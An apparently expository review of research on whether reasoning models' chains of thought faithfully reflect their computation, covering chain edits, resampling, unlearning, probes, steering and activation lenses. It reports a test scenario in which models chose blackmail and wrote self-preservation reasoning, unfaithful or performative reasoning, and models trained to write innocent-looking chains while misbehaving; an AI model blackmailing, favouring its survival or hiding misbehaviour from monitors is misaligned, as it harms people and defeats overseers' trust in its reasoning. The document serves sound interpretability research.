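| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Shuffled in groups of three words | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original chain | 84.2% |

Removing sentences that stated the answer outright made little difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. Even in mathematics, where the model often needed groups of five words, the order of the sentences mattered little. But order could matter much more while a model is still writing its chain, because it can use only the results it has reached so far, whereas a finished chain contains all the intermediate results.

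### When a model recovers from an edit

Current reasoning models write much longer chains and often correct themselves, which makes these tests harder to interpret. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of nine such models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They used only problems that all the models had solved. At five points in each chain, they made one of seven changes:

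- a correct step from another model, or a rewording of the whole chain so far
- random characters, or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about another topic

The model then wrote eight continuations from each edited chain. In most cases, at least five of the eight were still correct for nearly all the problems. This result would suggest, by the logic of the earlier tests, that the models ignore their text.

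A model can also keep its answer because it detects and corrects the error. After an unrelated paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its problem about a two-digit number. Expressions of doubt became more common after most types of edit, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The unrelated paragraph also lengthened the rest of the chain by 53 to 665 percent, depending on the model. These responses are evidence that the models do not ignore their written reasoning.

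Recovery also depends on the model's ability. In one comparison, the strongest model, QwQ-32B, recovered on 99.3 percent of problems and the smallest on 65.3 percent. When QwQ-32B continued the smallest model's edited chains, it still recovered on 97.1 percent. A high recovery rate may therefore show only that the model can solve the problem despite the edit.

Rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, unlike in the 2023 study. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote chains that were 22 to 62 percent shorter. In a separate test on the logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic, and the models' recovery rate rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points. A word with no information about the problem can therefore affect the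 answer by prompting the model to check its work.

### Sentences the model could have written

A more basic objection to editing is that the model would probably never have written the edited text. If it then behaves strangely or dismisses the edit, this may be weak evidence of how it uses its own sentences.

Macar and colleagues tested this objection with a fictional scenario in which models often resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider, some written by hand and others taken from other chains. These sentences had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then had each model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and selected those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some meanings blackmail stopped completely. Inserting text that the model did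 not generate at that point can therefore make a chain look less important than it is.

Choosing among sentences that a model sampled itself still counts as a causal intervention, because two continuations from the same point differ only in which sentences it sampled.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used the same idea to measure the importance of individual sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains, using ten mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each sentence in 20 chains, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The importance of a sentence is then the difference between the two sets of answers:

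importance = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose the model always answers 19 or 20, and answers 19 in 50 percent of continuations without the sentence and 90 percent with it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence did not change the shares, the importance would be zero.

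One of their problems asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. But the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110), because leading zeros are dropped, so the correct answer is 19. As the model pursues the wrong idea, its chance of ending with the right answer falls. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance rises sharply. It gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 binary digits, and much later explains why 20 was wrong.

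Lanham and colleagues' method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet and still answers wrongly. Across all the chains, calculations score highest under this older method, while planning sentences and those that express doubt or backtrack score highest under the new one. Once the model has written its plan, the calculations often follow almost automatically.

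Resampling also has a problem, because a model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing an idea until the model stopped writing it. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took one to four attempts to remove. Removing them hardly changed the decision, although a reader could easily have taken them as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

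These methods can still miss a sentence that matters. If two sentences each lead to the same answer, removing only one may not change that answer. Measuring importance this way also takes hundreds of continuations per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary.

### Removing a step from the weights

A model can still retrieve "Paris is the capital of France" from its weights after that sentence is deleted from its chain of thought. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the information from the weights. They had a model write a chain, then retrained part of its feed-forward blocks to make one step less likely, while trying to preserve its other behaviour. They then asked the question again without letting the model write a chain. If the answer changed, they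 concluded that the model had been using the information in that step.

Researchers tested four models on four sets of questions, using only questions that each model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. Removing at least one step changed the answer for 22 to 71 percent of the chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, removing steps changed the answer for a larger share of chains than inserting a mistake into the text did.

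This experiment measures something different from the others because the model writes no chain before its final answer. If the answer changes, that suggests the original chain included information the model uses, even though the model could answer without writing that information down. Post-hoc reasoning can therefore be at least partly faithful.

Retraining can also change answers by accident. On average, removing a step changed up to about 5 percent of the answers to other questions from the same dataset. Chains had about five steps, and a chain counted as faithful if removing any one of them changed the answer. If each removal had a 3 percent chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14 percent of chains would count as faithful by accident alone. Most of the results are well above this, but the lowest are not far from it. The test can also miss faithful chains, because retraining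 may fail to remove the information or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of removing the steps, so people can't reliably identify the information a model uses by judging which steps seem most relevant.

### Telling the failures apart

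Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine several tests to identify what is wrong with a chain of thought. They distinguish post-hoc reasoning from internalised reasoning, where the model reasons as it writes but doesn't express that reasoning in the text, and from encoded reasoning, where the text carries information in a form that people can't read. They compare how likely the model is to give its original answer when they remove the chain, reword it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem.

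If the answer remains likely without the chain of thought, the reasoning is probably post-hoc. If the model needs some text but unrelated text works just as well, the reasoning is probably internalised. If only rewording the chain makes the answer less likely, the exact words may matter more than their ordinary meaning. In models trained to have one of these faults, the matching measure usually detected it, though some signals weakened as training continued.

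Rewording also worsened the performance of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested, apparently because it removed their expressions of doubt. A poor result on the rewording test therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a hidden code. Liu and colleagues warn that a chain without any of these faults isn't necessarily faithful. A model influenced by a hint it doesn't mention could pass all three tests, because its answer would still depend on the ordinary meaning of the text.

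Training may make such problems more or less common. Rewarding only correct answers does not reward a model for making its answer depend on the chain. Penalising bad intentions in the chain can be worse. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which models learned to write innocent-looking chains while continuing to misbehave. But Zaman and Srivastava cite a study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often.

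### Easy questions and hard ones

How much a model relies on its chain of thought depends partly on how difficult the question is for it. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models gave the same answer with and without a chain more often when there were fewer numbers to add, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones on the same problems. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, a chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

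We would expect this if models rely on writing mainly when they can't get the answer in a single pass. Results for one model may therefore not apply to a stronger one, which could answer directly where the first needed several written steps. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a small reasoning model solved less than 20 percent of the time without a chain and more than 90 percent with one. On such tasks, the model needs something that happens while it writes, so the chain is much less likely to be post-hoc.

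Written reasoning can still be unfaithful in some ways when a task is hard. It may contain all the calculations a model needs without including the reason the model chose one method over another. A hint or a candidate's name can affect that choice even if every step that follows is correct and necessary.

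## What activations hold before the text says it

To find out what a model has already computed when it writes a given sentence, researchers read its activations while it is still writing, or change them and see what happens to the answer. Editing the chain of thought can't show this, though it can show whether the answer depends on the text.

A model's explanation can differ from its computation, even for a short sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds only the last digit, much like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying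 the 1, and then adding the tens.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines a number's size with circles like those Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

Haiku probably learned to add by predicting correct sums, and learned to explain addition separately, from texts in which people describe carrying. It also gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used the carried 1 in computing later tokens, and the same words might have accurately described how it got the answer. So for a chain of thought, it matters whether the answer is available inside the model before it appears in the text.

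### Three readings of an unfinished chain

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated this in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly need recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often need several steps. At the same points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

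- An attention probe reads one layer's activations at all positions so far.
- Forced answering cuts the chain off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, which is a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), reads only the text so far. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour an option.

A linear probe that reads one position at a time correctly predicted R1's MMLU answers only 32 percent of the time, barely above chance, so the model apparently doesn't keep its current answer in the activation at every token. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position, as an attention head does, and predicts the answer from the weighted sum of the activations. If only one token in a hundred clearly carries the answer, the probe can give that token most of the weight. This probe was right 88 percent of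 the time, averaged over all positions in a chain.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could name an option. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B a probability above 90 percent as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative because it reads like a search for an answer when the model is already confident in one.

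On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering started much lower and improved gradually, as the monitor did. To compare the two sets of questions, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the chain. The table gives the average difference between these rates:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
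| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that both methods improved at the same rate, though the probe could still have been more accurate throughout. The difference between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half its gap on the easy ones. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which could make them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern.

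In smaller models, probes could decode the answer only later in the chain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's chains, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that smaller models depend more on their written reasoning.

### Changes of mind and early stopping

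Boppana and colleagues tested whether a model's expressions of doubt are only a performance, using 522 of R1's MMLU chains. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. The monitor marked every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0 percent of the steps in the confident chains and 4.5 percent in the rest. Such steps were therefore about twice as common when the probe wasn't confident throughout, which is weaker than the paper's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe.

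The timing within a chain is less clear. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other ten-step stretches. On GPQA-Diamond this link disappeared, and the results changed substantially when the researchers altered the length of the stretch or the size of shift they counted as large. The text and the probe can still clearly match in individual chains. On a question about Python 3, R1 first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 its text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

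The probe can also save computation if a program stops the chain once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and uses the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The trade-off depends on the threshold. For R1, stopping at 95 percent confidence on MMLU saved 68 percent of the tokens, and stopping at 80 percent confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50 percent. In both cases, R1 kept 97 percent of its original accuracy.

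Much of the text therefore adds little to accuracy, especially on easy questions. But redundant text isn't necessarily a pretence. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but might have changed it if they had found one.

### Why an early readout may not be an early decision

Suppose a model's first guess matches its final answer on 88 of 100 questions. A probe that reads the guess will correctly predict the final answer 88 percent of the time, before the chain of thought begins. It will score the same whether the model's answer is already fixed or could still change in response to a good objection. The 12 questions where the guess and the final answer differ are the most informative, and an easy test has few of them.

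A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the answer. If a model tends to choose B on questions that are difficult for it, a probe that detects difficulty can predict B better than chance. If the model chooses B more often in general, a probe can exploit that preference without using any information about the question. A flexible probe might even compute part of the answer itself.

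Boppana and colleagues trained the same attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy was 28 percent, about chance. This control rules out less than it seems to, because no probe could predict random labels better than chance on questions it hasn't seen. A stronger control is to train a probe on activations from a network with random weights, because any success must come from the text and the probe rather than from anything the network learned. A classifier that reads only the prompt can show how well the question alone predicts the answer.

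Forced answering avoids some of these problems because the model's own layers produce the answer. But it shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. To find evidence of a decision, researchers have to change the early state and see whether the eventual choice changes.

### Steering the choice to use a tool

Some language models can call external tools, such as a weather service. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose whether to call one. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last position before the chain of thought to predict whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, where chance is 50 percent. The best probes scored above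 90 percent for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

The probes became less accurate about 5 percent of the way into the chain, then recovered to nearly 100 percent by its end. Their predictions before the chain and at its end matched in more than 80 percent of cases. The dip could mean that the choice is briefly unsettled during reasoning, or only that the choice is hard to detect from one token in the middle of a sentence.

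Differences between the prompts might also explain the early success. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and some BFCL requests don't match any available tool. The activation at the end of the prompt might record whether a suitable tool exists, which would make the choice predictable even if the model hadn't yet made it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice by steering. They averaged the early activations from cases with a tool call (μ₊) and without one (μ₋), took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the activation:

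v = μ₊ − μ₋

h_new = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a call, and a negative α pushes it away. They tested 100 new examples in each direction. At the strongest setting, steering changed these percentages of choices:

| Model and benchmark | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
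| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

They report an overall range of 7 to 79 percent, although the gentlest steering changed only 3 percent of choices in one setting. Adding an unrelated direction of similar size, which separated true statements from false ones, changed no choices. The effect therefore depends on which direction is added.

Two details make this weaker evidence for an early decision. First, the researchers added large multiples of the steering vector. If μ₊ is (3, 1) and μ₋ is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and α = 1 moves the average no-call activation exactly onto the average call activation. The researchers used α values from 4 to 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. In this example, α = 12 would move the same activation to (25, −10), far from both averages. Second, they added the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering could act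 on the reasoning as well as on the state before it. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it wrote a chain than when it answered directly, which suggests that the chain helped to produce the change.

The steered chains of thought often justified the new choice. When asked to "play baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. After steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes. On When2Call, they gave the same classification in 58 cases where steering had led Qwen3-4B to add a tool call. In 53 of these, they both judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions.

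Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation after the decision, but the invented reasons could also have helped produce the call. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could steer only the last position of the prompt, at a strength within the normal range, and then give the resulting chain to the unsteered model. If the text alone led that model to make the call, it would be more than a justification. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test by moving chains written with a hint to prompts without one.

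### Detecting a hint's influence

Hints can also lead to rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call a model's reasoning motivated if the model gives the hinted answer only when the prompt includes the hint, and aligned if it gives that answer with or without it. A reader who sees only the hinted prompt and the chain of thought may not be able to tell the two apart, especially if the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint.

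Nonlinear probes were trained on the activations of three models with between four and eight billion parameters, using four question sets and only chains of thought in which a keyword filter found no mention of the hint. At the end of the chain, the probes separated motivated cases from aligned ones better than GPT-5-nano did from the complete text, though the margin was smaller for Llama than for Qwen and Gemma. Before the chain began, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole chain.

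This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from many labelled examples while GPT-5-nano received only instructions. A classifier trained on the text would be a fairer comparison. Predicting motivated cases among all possible responses, including those where the model does not follow the hint, gave early AUROC scores of 65 to 82 percent. This signal is real but moderate, and it may partly reflect how difficult the questions are. A model that is uncertain of the answer is probably more likely to follow a hint, so a probe could predict the switch by detecting uncertainty instead of a plan to rationalise.

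Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify *which* option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen, accuracy on MMLU questions with an expert's hint was 99 percent at the start of the chain, fell towards the chance level of 25 percent in the middle, and rose to 95 percent near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. It can do this even if the middle of the chain doesn't hold the hint, because later positions can still attend to the cached vectors from where the hint appeared.

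At the end of the chain, the probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it. Finding the hint in the activations is therefore poor evidence that the hint influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the activation patterns their probes use have any causal role, and propose steering as a next step.

### Which steps matter

Activations may also reveal which parts of a chain a model needs. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied this with mathematics problems that five models could solve with a chain but usually not without one. They first cut each chain to the shortest opening part that was enough to reach the answer. They then tried removing steps from this part one at a time, and left a step out only if the model still answered correctly in at least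 four of five attempts and the shortened chain was still fairly probable text for the model.

The order of removal matters, because an early removal can make a later one impossible. The researchers compared three ways of choosing it:

| How they ranked the steps | Share of steps left, across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Influence on later steps, calculated inside the model | 18–31% |
| At random | 22–33% |
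| Judgement of another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31–43% |

The influence calculation measures how much the probabilities of later tokens change when the embeddings of an earlier step change slightly. It usually left the fewest steps, but its advantage over random order was small, and random order did better in one of the ten comparisons. Gemini's ranking was always worse than random order. So the model may not need the text that looks most important to an outside reader, as Tutek and colleagues also found with human readers.

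Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were at least 80 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. Gemini reached at most 60 percent, even with the preceding text. Because activations can't draw on later text, the probes predicted how important a step was before the model had written the steps that would use it.

Several controls strengthen this result. Probes on a randomly initialised model did worse, though still better than chance. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step without its context. A combination of surface properties, including a step's length, position and type, predicted importance much less well than the probes did. A smaller language model trained to judge the text also did worse than the probes, which answers part of the objection to untrained monitors. However,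 the researchers left out the steps that they removed only in the final stage, so the probes didn't have to classify many of the less clear cases.

Probes worked just as well when a *different* model processed the chain and supplied the activations, so the text must contain the information in a form that another model can extract. "Important" may mean something like "useful for solving this problem", which several capable models can detect, rather than something specific to one model's computation. The probes also don't show that a model uses its representation of importance when it generates the text that follows.

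### Moving activations into a run without reasoning

Activation patching can test whether an activation from a chain of thought is enough to produce an answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They took the activation at one token of the chain, inserted it at the same layer in the last position of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

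At least one such patch produced the correct answer in 99.5 percent of the examples, including many whose written chain had ended in a wrong answer. But a chain of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers allows 6,400 different patches, so a single success could be luck, and the share of patches that succeed is more informative. A randomly chosen correct chain had a larger share of successful patches than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82 percent of the time. This suggests that failing chains contain useful states that the model doesn't carry forward consistently. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends the method by training probes to predict which states will succeed.

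To show that activations held the answer before the text stated it, a patch has to work with an activation from before the answer appears. If the chain has already stated "so the total is 42", an activation after that sentence may only carry the written number.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, moved the outputs of particular attention heads instead of whole activations. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. They inserted the outputs just after the words "The answer is" in a run without reasoning. One of their measures uses the margin M, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token:

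recovery = (M_patched − M_without) / (M_with − M_without)

If the margin is −1 without a chain, 3 with one and 1 after patching, the patch recovers half the difference. Patching single heads had little effect, but patching a group together moved the output substantially towards that of the run with reasoning. Patching in outputs from a different problem's chain also helped, though less, and random values didn't help. The heads therefore seem to carry both details of the problem and something more general about how to answer.

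Switching off one such group of heads lowered accuracy with a chain of thought on 32 problems from 66 percent (21 correct) to zero. Switching off randomly chosen heads lowered it to 38 percent (12 correct). But the targeted heads also help the model keep the problem separate from the worked example in the prompt and write the final answer in the expected place, so some of the loss may come from failures at these tasks rather than at arithmetic.

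### Starting a chain from inside

Steering can also make a model reason when the prompt asks for an immediate answer. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder entries whose activity differed most between direct prompts and prompts for a chain of thought. They strengthened selected entries only at the first generated token, which tests an early state more cleanly than steering throughout the chain.

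Strengthening the entries raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Suppressing them lowered performance even when the prompt asked for reasoning. Adding the full average difference between the two kinds of prompt was much less effective, probably because that difference also reflects formatting and length. On GPQA, strengthening the entries gave no consistent improvement.

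The steered Llama model wrote out some of its reasoning. Its responses to the mathematics problems averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 for direct answers and 234 for ordinary chains of thought. An activation at the first token can therefore determine whether the model starts to work through a problem, but much of the reasoning may still depend on the written steps.

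## Translating activations into words

A probe tests an activation for one property, which the researcher has to think of first. Other methods translate an activation into words without needing a property to be specified, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. How well this works depends partly on the activation's format, because a translation loses whatever its words can't express.

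### The logit lens and activation oracles

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's unembedding table directly to it to score every token, skipping the remaining layers.

In the toy network that completes "The capital of France is", the activation at "is" starts at (0.5, −0.5) and moves to (1.5, 0.5) after attention. The unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Lyon" and (1, −2) for "banana". After attention, the logit lens gives these tokens scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so "Paris" already leads. Before attention, the scores are 0, −0.5 and 1.5, so "banana" leads. That lead doesn't mean the activation represents bananas, because the unembedding table fits the last layer, and earlier layers may use different coordinates.

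An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Training one requires activations for which researchers already know the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10 percent. The oracles also confidently made up answers. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker may simply guess yes.

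### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the logit lens's assumption about coordinates with a measurement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a very small change to each number in a middle layer's activation would change each number in the last layer's activation, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over 1,000 passages of text:

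J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

They then multiply an activation h by J and apply the usual last steps of the model, where U is the unembedding table and norm rescales the vector:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. The averaging matters because a state that represents a spider may make the model more likely to output "8" in one prompt and "web" in another. Over many prompts, these prompt-specific effects should mostly cancel out and leave a general tendency to output "spider".

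Suppose the later layers of the toy network, on average, keep the first number of an activation and reverse the sign of the second. For the activation (1, −1), the logit lens gives "Paris" 0, "Lyon" −1 and "banana" 3. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (1, 1). If we leave out the rescaling, the scores become 2, 1 and −1, so "Paris" ranks highest instead of "banana".

This procedure gives every token its own direction in the middle layer. The direction for "Paris" in the example is (1, −1). A real vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of points that combine a small number of the directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative strengths. Any activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the nearest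 such point, and a remainder. A sparse autoencoder splits activations similarly, but it learns its dictionary of directions instead of deriving it from the vocabulary.

Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model's layers, the lens shows mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the next token. In between, it often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, such as "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five.

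The Jacobian lens also found known intermediate steps more reliably than earlier methods on six sets of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, did worst. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from the first layers where the Jacobian lens was readable.

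### Whether the model uses these words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processes, and people can talk and reason about a piece of information once the brain broadcasts it to all of these processes. The researchers test whether the J-space has similar functions, but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

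One function of these representations is verbal report. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. They then swapped the activation's strengths along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". The method chooses directions for their effect on the model's words, which makes this result less surprising.

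Unspoken reasoning is a harder test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Exchanging the direction for "spider" for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first, and that the exchange doesn't change the answer directly, as it would if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8".

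To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the researchers built vectors for concepts from average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the exchanges with each:

| Test | J-lens directions | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item (new item reaches the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
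| Two-step question (new answer comes first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the first test and 10 to 15 percent in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The remainder's 28 percent isn't negligible, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the relevant J-space strengths at their normal values. The remainder therefore seems to work largely by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

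The evidence for deliberate control is mixed. The researchers asked the model to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Midway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive layers, though the model wrote only the sentence. But on tasks like this, just mentioning the topic made it appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the topic did little to keep it out of the lens, and calling the topic irrelevant worked better.

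If many processes can read the J-space, the same exchange should also have the right effect on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across countries, months, animals and number words, exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside a workspace whose directions don't match the number words.

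The network's weights give some evidence for broadcasting. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they amplify the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones.

Routine processing seems to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Eight passages gave similar results. The word "Spanish" also appeared in the lens during the continuation, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the current task depends on it.

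### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a given text. But in translation, summaries, open trivia questions and sonnets, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

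Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the tasks that hold up without the J-space as more automatic. It is hard to tell which tasks are automatic, since the exam and the trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the exam scores held up. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not depending on the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

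Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A written chain of thought can apparently hold some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

Suppression also made the model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. The same thing happened when it described other people's experiences, so the effect is poor evidence that its original self-descriptions reported an inner state.

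### What the lens leaves out

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Similarly, at most about 15 percent of sparse autoencoder entries lined up with the J-space, after the researchers excluded entries that simply predict the next token. Many of the others concerned details of the text, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

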